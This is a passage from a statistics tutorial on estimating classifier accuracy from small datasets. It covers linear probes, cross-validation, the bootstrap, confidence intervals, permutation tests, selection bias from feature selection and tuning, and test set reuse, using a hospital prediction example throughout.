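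Researchers who study language models often use a similar method, the linear probe. They run texts through the model, record its internal activations, and train a logistic regression on them to recognise some property of the text. In Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, each layer gives 3,584 activations per word or word fragment. By Cover's count, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 3,585 texts in general position, so it could fit 100 such texts perfectly even if their labels were random. With few labels, a probe's accuracy on new texts therefore depends on shrinkage and on how clearly the activations separate the classes.

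A probe can be trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of on the activations themselves. The autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If one of these features matched the property of interest, the probe might need only a handful of labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples in the small-data tests. It used validation to choose the best method for each task, both with and without the autoencoder probes among the candidates. Adding these probes brought no consistent improvement, whether labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. Ordinary methods such as penalised logistic regression on the raw activations are therefore a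 sensible default.

### Choosing a starting point

The sizes below are for training only, and the team should check them by simulation or with a learning curve.

| Situation | Where to start | Approximate training size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 20 predictors with simple effects | Logistic regression with shrinkage | 2,000 for the hospital |
| Too few patients for that | Fewer predictors, chosen without looking at the outcomes | 900 for five predictors |
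| Curves or interactions that experts expect | The same regression with those terms added | 100 more per extra parameter |
| Many unknown interactions | Boosted trees, compared with regression | 10,000 or more |
| Thousands of features, some of them strong | A simple linear classifier | 40 to 60, more if the classes are unequal |
| Thousands of features, all weak | Better measurements, if possible | 500 or more |
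| A stable list of features | A large collaborative study | Several thousand |
| Images or text with few labels | A penalised linear classifier on a pretrained model | Depends on the model, so plot a learning curve |

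## Estimating accuracy when there is no data to spare for a test set

Suppose the hospital team can recruit only 300 patients, about 90 of whom have the complication. That is too few to train its 20-parameter model well, let alone to set some aside for a good test. The team can still estimate the model's accuracy by using the same patients for training and testing at different times.

Most of these methods train on fewer examples than the final model will use, so they tend to make it look slightly worse than it is. This bias is usually much smaller than the chance error in the estimate. In the two-class model used earlier to explain overfitting, with 100 features and δ = 2, classifiers trained on 50 examples have an average true accuracy of 71.8%. The average falls to 71.1% with the 45 examples that ten-fold cross-validation would train on, 70.3% with 40 (five-fold) and 69.5% with 35 (a 70/30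 split).

### Single splits and cross-validation

The simplest method is to split the patients once at random, train on 210 and test on the other 90. For the model trained on those 210 patients, the estimate is unbiased and the binomial intervals apply. But only about 27 of the test patients would have the complication, so a measured sensitivity of 70% would have an interval of roughly 52% to 84%.

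In their experiment on injured patients, Collins and colleagues tried single splits, with 140 patients for training and 60 for testing. The test c-statistics varied widely and averaged well below the full-data value of 0.815. Estimates from the bootstrap, described below, came closer to that value. The comparison is a little unfair to splitting, because a model trained on only 140 patients really is worse.

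Cross-validation tests on all 300 patients, which reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate. Repeating it with new random groups and averaging the results removes the variation due to how the team divided the patients, but not the variation due to which 300 it recruited. Repeated random splits work similarly. The team trains on a random 80% or 90% of the patients, tests on the rest, and averages the results over 25 or more splits.

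All these averages describe the training procedure rather than the particular model it produced. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the model's true error once the patients' features are fixed. Cross-validation on a second set of patients with identical features but new outcomes would therefore be just as good a guide to the first model's error. In simulations of logistic regression, they found a small correlation between estimated and true error.

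### When leave-one-out goes wrong

Testing on one patient at a time almost removes the bias from smaller training sets, but it can cause a worse problem.

Suppose a dataset has 200 patients, 100 with a complication and 100 without, and their features carry no information about who has it. A classifier ignores the features and predicts whichever class is more common in its training set. If future patients are also evenly divided, its true accuracy is 50%. When leave-one-out cross-validation holds out a patient with the complication, the training set has 99 patients with it and 100 without, so the classifier predicts "no complication" and is wrong. Holding out a patient without the complication makes the classifier predict "complication", which is also wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore 0%.

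Five-fold cross-validation avoids this if every group contains 20 patients of each class. The classifier then gets exactly half of each group right, however it breaks the tie.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, worked out the error exactly for this classifier when each label is a coin toss. Their formula gives these results for 100 examples and ordinary random groups:

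| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Independent test cases that would be as precise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-fold | 6.4 points | 61 |
| Five-fold | 7.0 points | 51 |
| Ten-fold | 7.8 points | 41 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.0 points | 11 |

Leave-one-out does badly here almost entirely because of exact ties, which occur in about 8% of samples and give an estimated accuracy of 0%. Even the apparent accuracy of this simple classifier has a typical error of only 5 points. Nachum and colleagues also proved that for any method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors, there is some problem this hard. This worst-case result doesn't mean that two groups are generally best, because two-fold cross-validation trains on only half the data.

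The c-statistic has a similar weakness. If the hospital's lasso drops every predictor, it gives each patient the complication rate of the training set. In leave-one-out, that rate is 89 out of 299 for every patient with the complication and 90 out of 299 for every patient without it. Every patient with the complication therefore gets a lower risk than every patient without it, and the c-statistic is 0 instead of 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that the error can also go the other way. A dummy rule that scores each case by the negative of the training average gets a perfect c-statistic of 1 on random data.

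### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

The bootstrap can estimate the optimism in a model's apparent performance and subtract it. Collins and colleagues give these steps:

1. Train the model on all the patients and measure its apparent performance.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from these patients, with replacement, and repeat the whole training procedure on it.
3. Measure the new model's performance on the bootstrap sample and on the original patients. The first figure minus the second is an estimate of the optimism.
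4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times and average the optimism.
5. Subtract this average from the apparent performance.

If the apparent c-statistic is 0.80 and the average optimism is 0.07, the corrected value is 0.73. This estimates the average performance of models trained on all 300 patients, so the team doesn't have to train on a smaller set. Collins and colleagues say that cross-validation often performs about as well.

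The correction can fail badly for classifiers that memorise their training set. A bootstrap sample includes about 63% of the original patients, some of them more than once, so step 3 tests the new model partly on patients it has already seen. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule trained on coin-toss labels classifies 100% of the bootstrap sample correctly. In the original data, it is right for the 63% of patients it has seen and for half of the others, about 82% in total. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, which gives a corrected accuracy of 82%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

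Efron and Tibshirani designed their .632+ bootstrap for such cases. It combines the error on patients left out of each bootstrap sample with the apparent error, and gives the apparent error less weight the more the classifier overfits. In the coin-toss example, the apparent error gets zero weight and the estimate is 50%, which is correct. The simpler correction is adequate for the hospital's logistic regression, but cross-validation is safer for random forests or nearest neighbours.

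### How large the errors are

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured how far cross-validated accuracy can be from true accuracy in studies that classify brain scans. Half of the 642 studies it surveyed had 89 samples or fewer.

His first evidence came from real brain data. He and his colleagues had split each dataset in half, cross-validated classifiers on one half, and tested them on the other. Cross-validation overestimated the test accuracy by at least 10 percentage points one time in twenty, and underestimated it by at least that much equally often.

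He then simulated two overlapping classes that a linear support vector machine could tell apart with 75% accuracy, and tested each classifier on 10,000 new cases. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The columns headed "from folds" show the range a researcher would calculate from the spread of results across the test parts:

| Examples | Leave-one-out, actual | Leave-one-out, from folds | 50 random splits, actual | 50 random splits, from folds |
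| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

With 100 examples, the binomial formula alone gives an error of ±7 points in the accuracy estimate, so most of the error would remain even with perfect methods. Varoquaux confirmed this when he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, fixed in advance, and found errors about as large.

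Varoquaux's other evidence was a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers scored each entry on two test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and the two scores differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. He halved this to get the error of a single score, but if the two errors are independent, he should have divided by √2, which gives about 11 points. This is the error of a small test set, not of cross-validation, but it shows that holding back 30 cases does not give a precise estimate of accuracy either.

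With errors this large, a classifier can score well by luck. Varoquaux took one person's brain scans, recorded while the person looked at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second session so that the scans could not predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, which differed in the classifier, the number of brain locations selected and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Scans from the same session resemble one another, so four sessions contain far less information than the same number of independent scans would. This is only one person's data, but a researcher who tried these pipelines on four sessions and published the best result would have reported a clear effect where none existed.

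### Why the folds understate the error

The usual way to calculate an error bar for a cross-validated accuracy is to divide the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds. In Varoquaux's simulation, this gave error bars that were 73% of the correct width for leave-one-out and only 26% for 50 random splits. Increasing the number of splits to 200 would halve the error bar but add almost no information about the accuracy.

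The calculation assumes that the folds are independent, but their training sets overlap, and each patient is a test case in one fold and a training case in the others. Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the estimate into three parts. With n examples in groups of m, it is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single test result, ω is the covariance between two results in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between results in different folds. The usual error bar ignores γ. In their simulation of a linear regression with 30 features, γ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per coefficient.

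"No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation" (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula applied to the results of one cross-validation can estimate the variance of its accuracy estimate without bias for every possible problem. Because the folds share data, their accuracies can all be too high or too low together, and a single run contains only one instance of this shared error. Repeating cross-validation on the same data doesn't help, because every run has the same shared error.

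### Intervals that are wide enough

The theorem does not rule out methods that do more than a single ordinary cross-validation. Bates and colleagues showed why such methods are needed by fitting a lasso to 90 examples with 1,000 features. Simple intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

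Their solution is to check cross-validation against data it has not used:

1. Set one group of patients aside and cross-validate on the others.
2. Train a model on all those others and test it on the group set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two error estimates, and subtract the part that comes from testing on a small group (the variance of the individual results divided by the group's size).
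4. Average over all groups and many random divisions. After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root is the standard error.

This method is called nested cross-validation, though that name more often means repeating feature selection and tuning inside each training part. In a simulation of logistic regression with 20 features and 100 examples, simple 90% intervals missed the model's true error 18% of the time. The intervals from nested cross-validation missed it 8% of the time and were 1.2 times as wide. The method is slow, since 200 random divisions into ten groups require about 20,000 model fits, but *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) presents a faster way to do it for penalized regression models.

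A cheaper correction, from Nadeau and Bengio, uses K random splits. If s is the standard deviation of the K results, the standard error is

s × √(1/K + test size/training size).

The second term does not depend on the number of splits. For Varoquaux's 50 splits, the formula widens the error bar by a factor of 3.7, close to the 3.8 needed in his simulation. If the hospital makes 25 splits into 270 and 30 patients and gets an average accuracy of 78%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the correction raises the standard error from 1.5 points to 2.9. The corrected 95% interval is 72% to 84%.

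Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 methods on 19 prediction problems. For up to 100 examples, they recommend the method of Bates and colleagues, with five groups and at least 25 repetitions, or a more conservative alternative. For larger datasets, they recommend the Nadeau and Bengio correction with at least 25 splits into 90% training and 10% test data.

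### Permutation tests

The team can use a permutation test to check whether its classifier has found any signal. This means shuffling the outcomes many times and repeating the entire analysis after each shuffle. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one, all divided by 1,000.

The test needs no assumption about what accuracy chance would produce. In the leave-one-out example with 100 patients in each class, every shuffle also gives 0%, so that result is not evidence of a real difference between the classes. Varoquaux considers such tests a good safeguard, but a keyword search suggested that only about 15% of publications on decoding brain scans use them.

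A small p-value doesn't mean that the classifier is accurate. With 1,000 examples in two equal classes, a classifier with 55% accuracy would easily pass the test but be useless for most purposes. The test also doesn't give a confidence interval for the accuracy, or show that the classifier is using the intended signal. For example, if most patients with the complication came from one ward, a classifier that recognised the ward would pass.

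The shuffling must also account for how the data are grouped. In Varoquaux's four-session example, the sessions are the independent units, so a valid test either swaps the two labels throughout a session or leaves them unchanged. That allows only 16 arrangements, which form pairs with identical scores, so the p-value cannot be below 1/8.

### Whether to split

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, found that 54 of 119 medical studies split their data into training and test sets, using an average of 69% for training. Riley and colleagues recommend training on all the data instead of splitting it, and validating by resampling. Collins and colleagues argue that splitting a small dataset produces a worse model and an imprecise test, while in a very large dataset overfitting is so slight that the test adds nothing. Researchers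 may also be tempted to repeat a random split until they like the result.

Varoquaux describes a large independent test set as the standard remedy for overfitting through repeated analysis choices. It tests the model that people will use, and it is hard to misuse if nobody looks at it until the end of the analysis. Resampling is easy to get wrong. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models, found that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models and 9 of 38 bootstrapped ones had handled feature selection and tuning properly. The claim that very large datasets need no test is reasonable for a 20-parameter regression, but not for the nearest-neighbour rule, which memorises a training set of any size.

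The cost of a split depends on sample size. For the hospital's model, the shrinkage formula with an R² of 0.1 gives these average calibration slopes, next to the precision of a measured sensitivity of 70%:

| Patients | Slope, training on all | Slope, training on 70% | 95% interval from the other 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.62 | 0.54 | ±17 points |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.79 | ±9 points |
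| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.88 | ±7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | ±3 points |

Splitting a dataset of 300 patients harms the model and gives a nearly useless test, so Riley and colleagues are clearly right to advise against it. With 10,000 patients, a split does the model almost no harm and protects against mistakes in the analysis. Splitting becomes the better choice at around 3,000 patients, which is enough to train on 2,000 and test on 1,000. A flexible model needs more training data, which raises that number. But such models can take too long to train hundreds of times, and in that case Collins and colleagues accept a split if both parts are very large.

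### A recommended procedure

For a dataset like the hospital's, a team can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the whole analysis before looking at any results, including how to choose features and settings.
2. If there are enough patients to train and test well, lock a test set away now. Otherwise keep all of them for training.
3. Make at least 25 random splits of 90% and 10%, with the same share of complications in each part and all of a patient's records on the same side. Repeat every step of the analysis in each training part. For a regression, the bootstrap with 500 samples is a good alternative for the estimate itself.
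4. Calculate the interval with the Nadeau and Bengio correction, or with the method of Bates and colleagues if there are 100 patients or fewer.
5. If it is doubtful whether the features carry any information, add a permutation test.
6. If the data come from several hospitals, also leave out one hospital at a time. Collins and colleagues describe a covid-19 model, developed on 74,944 patients, whose c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 when its developers left out each of nine UK regions in turn.
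7. Train the final model on all the patients outside any locked test set. If there is a test set, use it once. If not, report the resampled accuracy as an estimate for the procedure, and test the model on new patients before doctors rely on it.

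## How feature selection, tuning and repeated testing inflate accuracy

Cross-validation is trustworthy only if the team repeats, within each training part, every step that uses the outcomes. Teams often pick the most promising features using all their patients, then cross-validate a classifier that uses only those features. This can make worthless measurements look like an accurate test.

### How selected features carry the noise of the test cases

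Suppose the hospital has 50 patients with the complication and 50 without. It measures 1,000 substances in their blood, none related to the complication. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.2. By chance, the ten largest of the 1,000 differences will average about 0.58. The team keeps those ten substances and then starts cross-validation.

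The patients in every test part helped create these differences, so a random tenth of them will show the same differences on average. Over ten substances, that puts the two groups of test patients about 1.8 standard deviations apart (√10 × 0.58). The nearest-average rule will classify about 80% of these patients correctly, but only 50% of new patients. If the team had 10,000 substances to choose from, the false accuracy would be about 85%.

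If the team instead selects ten substances separately in each training part, the test patients do not influence the choice. Their averages for those substances then differ only by chance, and the estimated accuracy is about 50%, as it should be.

### Gene studies before and after correction

Early studies of gene activity reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with an accuracy of 90% or more. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets. One had 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, and the other had 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples. They compared the error rates when they selected genes once, on all the samples, with those when they repeated the selection in each training part:

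| Data | Classifier | Error, genes selected once | Error, selection repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon | Fisher's discriminant | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | Fisher's discriminant | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon, shuffled labels | Support vector machine | about 10% | 40–45% |

The errors of 6.5% and 0% are for classifiers using three genes, the corrected colon error is for eight or more, and the errors in the last row are for eight. The corrected error in the last row is below 50% because the classes are unequal in size, and random guesses in the same proportions as the classes would be wrong 46% of the time.

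To check the correction, Ambroise and McLachlan also split the colon samples in half 50 times, each time selecting genes and training the classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The average test error never fell below 17.5%. Ten-fold cross-validation within the training halves, with gene selection repeated in each fold, gave nearly the same error rates.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, simulated a study with 20 samples and 6,000 genes of pure noise. Simon (2003) reports in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* that testing on the training samples gave a perfect score in 98.2% of the simulated datasets. Cross-validating only after selecting the genes still gave a perfect score in 90.2%. Repeating the selection for each left-out sample raised the median to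 11 errors out of 20. The number of errors still ranged from 0 to 20, so even correct cross-validation can produce a perfect score from noise when the sample is this small.

Simon also describes a breast cancer study that predicted which patients would develop metastases within five years. Among the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the error rate was 27% with flawed validation and 41% when the validation repeated every step. The researchers reported the 41% only in supplementary results on a website. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* lists a number of publications that still made this mistake after these warnings.

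### Five validation schemes on pure noise

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how the bias depends on sample size and on which steps a team repeats. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples, split equally between two classes, with 50 features of random noise, and ran each analysis 50 times at each sample size. Any accuracy other than 50% therefore came from chance or from an error in the validation method.

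They tried two algorithms. The more complex one was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which started with all the features and dropped the least useful one at a time. The simpler one was a logistic regression on the ten features that differed most between the classes by a t-test. Both had settings to tune. These are the results for the five validation schemes:

| Scheme | Features selected on | Settings tuned on | Accuracy on noise |
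| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training/test split | Training part | Training part | About 50% at every size |
| Nested cross-validation | Training parts | Training parts | About 50% at every size |
| Only selection outside | All data | Training parts | Significantly above 50% at every size |
| Only tuning outside | Training parts | All data | Close to 50%, but significantly above it at 56% of sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |
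| "K-fold" | All data | All data | Far above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 examples |

Vabalas and colleagues' label "K-fold" is misleading because the scheme's bias comes from selecting features and settings on all the data before making the folds. Their nested cross-validation also used ten folds and was not biased. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation is fine for a classifier whose features and settings were fixed without looking at the data.

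The calculation for the blood measurements shows why 1,000 examples did not remove the bias. If a team uses all its data to select ten of 50 noise features, the nearest-average rule falsely appears to be roughly 80% accurate with 20 examples, 65% with 100 and 55% with 1,000. The bias falls slowly because chance differences between the classes shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Vabalas and colleagues also found that, with the sample size fixed at 100, the bias of both algorithms grew as the number of features increased from 20 to 200.

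Feature selection probably inflated accuracy more than tuning did because it offers far more choices. There are about ten billion ways to choose ten features from 50, but tuning chose among only 49 combinations of settings for the support vector machine and 20 for logistic regression. With a finer grid of settings, the flawed scheme became more biased for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression. Vabalas and colleagues warn that tuning could matter more in studies that rely less on feature selection.

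Another test used data with a real signal, where ten of the 50 features had class averages half a standard deviation apart, making the best possible accuracy about 79%. Accuracy estimates from nested cross-validation and the training/test split rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 examples. With fewer than 60 examples, the flawed scheme often reported 100%. A team that relied on it would have concluded that a tiny study was enough and that more data made the classifier worse.

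In a smaller example, Vabalas and colleagues used ten random points with two features each. They trained one support vector machine on all ten points and another on eight, then tested both on the remaining two. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first classified 81% of the test points correctly and the second 50%. They present this as an illustration of tuning, but the first classifier was trained on the test points, so its 81% is an apparent accuracy.

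### Why tuning biases the estimate

Suppose a team tries 20 amounts of shrinkage, cross-validates each and reports the best result. Even if the team selects features correctly, the reported accuracy will tend to be too high because it is the highest of 20 noisy estimates.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, isolated this effect. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 40 samples and 6,000 features, and repeated feature selection in every fold, so only the tuning used all the samples. One classifier assigned each sample to the class with the nearest average, after shrinking the class averages towards each other by a tuned amount. Its lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%, although its true error was 50%. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%. For each classifier,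 the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

They explain the bias with a simple argument. Suppose k settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest estimate is then too low with probability

1 − (1/2)ᵏ,

which is 97% for five settings and 99.9% for ten.

The remedy is nested cross-validation, which treats tuning as part of training and repeats it in every fold. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that Stone described this method in 1974. In Varma and Simon's noise data, it gave an average error of 54.2% for the nearest-average rule. They attribute the 4 points above 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the training size cannot matter when the features are noise. A more likely cause is the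 weakness of leave-one-out described earlier, since holding out one sample tilts the training set slightly against that sample's class.

The bias is much smaller in larger datasets with a real signal and few settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a flexible classifier with two settings on 13 public datasets, most with several hundred examples or more. Tuning once on all the data made the error look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower than tuning in each fold. That would hardly matter to a hospital deciding whether a model is useful, but it is as large as many of the differences between competing algorithms. A researcher who tuned a new method on all the data and its rivals in each fold could easily report an improvement that does not exist.

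Tuning too many settings also makes the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot compared their classifier with a version that had a separate setting for each feature. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the extra settings improved the score used for tuning but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. On an image dataset with 1,300 training examples, they lowered the test error from 3.0% to 2.2%. A team with little data should therefore tune only one or two settings.

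### The best of many worthless classifiers

A separate test set doesn't prevent this problem if the team uses it repeatedly. Suppose 50 classifiers guess at random, independently of one another, and the team tests each on the same 100 cases. Each classifier has a 1.8% chance of getting at least 61 right. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 59%.

The average result of the best classifier is about 50% plus 2.25 standard errors, because the largest of 50 independent normal values is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 test cases, the standard error is 5 points, so the best classifier averages 61%. This is well within the 19 points of error that the general bound for choosing among classifiers allows. The table gives the average for other numbers of cases and classifiers:

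| Test cases | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 64% | 70% | 79% |
| 100 | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Adding test cases reduces the bias much more than trying fewer classifiers does. The bias is also smaller if the classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same cases, because the team then has fewer different results to choose from. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 50 classifiers and 100 cases, the best accuracy averages 58% at a correlation of 0.5 and just under 54% at 0.9.

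Cross-validation can inflate accuracy more than the table suggests. Rao, Fung and Rosales, in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, gave 100 cases random labels and measured the leave-one-out accuracy of up to a million classifiers. The best of ten scored 62%, the best of 1,000 scored 75% and the best of a million scored 86%. If the classifiers had instead guessed independently on 100 test cases, the best scores would have been 58%, 66% and 74%. The gap is probably because leave-one-out estimates can vary much more than results on a test set of the same size.

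Choosing the best of a realistic number of classifiers, far fewer than a million, can also produce a large bias. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) applied 124 variants of ten standard methods to gene data with shuffled labels, and estimated each variant's error with correct five-fold cross-validation. The median of the lowest error was 31% for the colon data described above and 41% for 102 prostate samples. Always predicting "tumour" for the colon data would give an error of only 35%, so the 31% is less striking than it looks. Choosing among methods caused more of the bias than choosing settings within a method. Varoquaux's experiment with almost 50 pipelines on one person's brain scans is another example of this problem.

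Boulesteix and Strobl also took random subsets of the data with the real labels. The lowest error stayed at about 12% to 13% for the colon data and 5% to 6% for the prostate data, whether they used 60% or 95% of the samples. With fewer samples, each classifier was worse, but the error estimates also varied more, so the lowest estimate fell further below the true error. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so a small study can look as good as a larger one if a team reports only its best result.

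They suggest reporting the lowest error next to the typical lowest error on shuffled labels. For the colon data, that would be 11% against a baseline of 31%. The baseline reflects the number of attempts, but 11% still underestimates the chosen classifier's error.

Using test results to build a new classifier can inflate accuracy more than using them to pick the best existing one. Suppose the team takes its 50 worthless classifiers, reverses the predictions of each one that scored below 50%, and predicts whatever the majority predicts. This combined classifier will score about 71% on the same 100 test cases, compared with 61% for the best single classifier, but still 50% on new cases. If there were 10,000 test cases, it would score about 52% on them.

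### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

By this reasoning, the best-known image benchmarks should be badly overfitted, because thousands of researchers have used the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of published models on the new images:

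| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The drops are too large to be chance, since the uncertainty on the new sets is only about 1 point. Recht and colleagues argue that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, rather than because researchers had adapted their models to the old test images. Researchers had more opportunity to adapt later models to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made those models fall in the rankings, but the order hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest of their new images, the results matched the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

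They also point out that better models lost fewer percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the stable ranking, because a model with 98.4% accuracy makes so few errors that even a large relative increase lowers its accuracy by only a few points. Its error rate nearly tripled on the new CIFAR-10 images, while the random-features model's less than doubled.

Yadav and Bottou also found no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, as cited in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores on one test set throughout, but a separate one decided the final ranking. The researchers compared scores on the two sets and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

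The size of the test set explains much of this. The original ImageNet test uses 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. Even among a million equally good and independent models, the highest score would be less than 1 point too high. The models tested also differed in accuracy by far more than that, so the highest scores mostly went to models that really were better.

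*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that reusing a test set does less harm when the models tested on it are similar. Researchers usually modify one another's models, so the models make many of the same mistakes. As with the correlated classifiers above, luck inflates the best score among a thousand similar models much less than among a thousand independent ones. The paper also cites evidence that reuse does less harm when there are many classes, and a proof that it is safer if researchers only check whether each new model beats the previous best.

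A small medical study has little of this protection. If the hospital tested 50 classifiers with a true accuracy of 80% on the same 90 patients, and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best would score about 87%, 7 points above its true accuracy.

### Nested cross-validation step by step

Suppose the hospital has 300 patients and wants to select features and choose among 20 amounts of shrinkage. It can use nested cross-validation as follows:

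1. Write down the complete recipe, including how to fill in missing values, select features and choose the amount of shrinkage.
2. Divide the patients at random into ten outer groups with similar complication rates. Keep all of a patient's records in the same group.
3. Set one outer group of 30 patients aside, and divide the other 270 into five inner groups.
4. For each amount of shrinkage, select features and train on four inner groups, then test on the fifth. Do this for each inner group in turn and average the results.
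5. Take the amount of shrinkage with the best average. Select features and train again with it on all 270 patients.
6. Test this model once on the 30 patients set aside.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other outer groups. The average of the ten test results is the estimated accuracy.
8. To build the final model, apply steps 4 and 5 to all 300 patients. Report the accuracy from step 7, not the best inner result.

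This takes 1,010 model fits for the estimate and 101 for the final model, which is quick for a regression. The ten outer models will often use different features and amounts of shrinkage, which is normal because the estimate is for the whole model-building process. The team can also choose between types of classifier in step 4, but it must not run the procedure once for each type and report the best result. The estimate still needs an error bar that accounts for overlapping training sets.

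The team should also check for these leaks:

- **Recycled feature lists.** A list of promising features from an earlier analysis of the same patients has already used the test cases.
- **Preparation on all the data.** Vabalas and colleagues warn that normalisation and outlier removal can leak too. Steps that ignore the outcomes usually do little harm, but it is safest to repeat them in each training part.
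- **Removing difficult cases.** When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated selection bias almost disappeared. They note that any classifier will look good once the hard cases are gone.
- **Copied cases.** If the team duplicates patients with the complication to balance the classes before it splits the data, copies of the same patient can end up on both sides.
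- **Related cases.** Samples from the same patient or laboratory batch can leak in the same way.
- **Choices made after testing.** These include the risk threshold, the definition of the outcome and the decision to try one more classifier.
- **Pretrained models.** The data used for pretraining may have included the test cases.

The permutation test described earlier can also reveal many of these leaks if the team shuffles the outcomes before the first step of the analysis. If the average accuracy on shuffled outcomes is clearly better than guessing, information about the test outcomes is reaching the classifier.

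## Judging a high accuracy reported from a small study

In several fields, large studies report lower accuracy than small ones, even though more training data usually makes a classifier better. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants, and the correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 among nine that used other data, such as gene activity or eye tracking.

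In a 2018 competition, 49 teams with about 170 members tried to tell patients with depression from healthy volunteers, using brain scans of 2,240 people. Many smaller studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more, but the teams reached only 60% to 65% on a large independent test set. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes this result. It also cites a survey by Neuhaus and Popescu, in which accuracy tended to be lower in larger samples, with correlations of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

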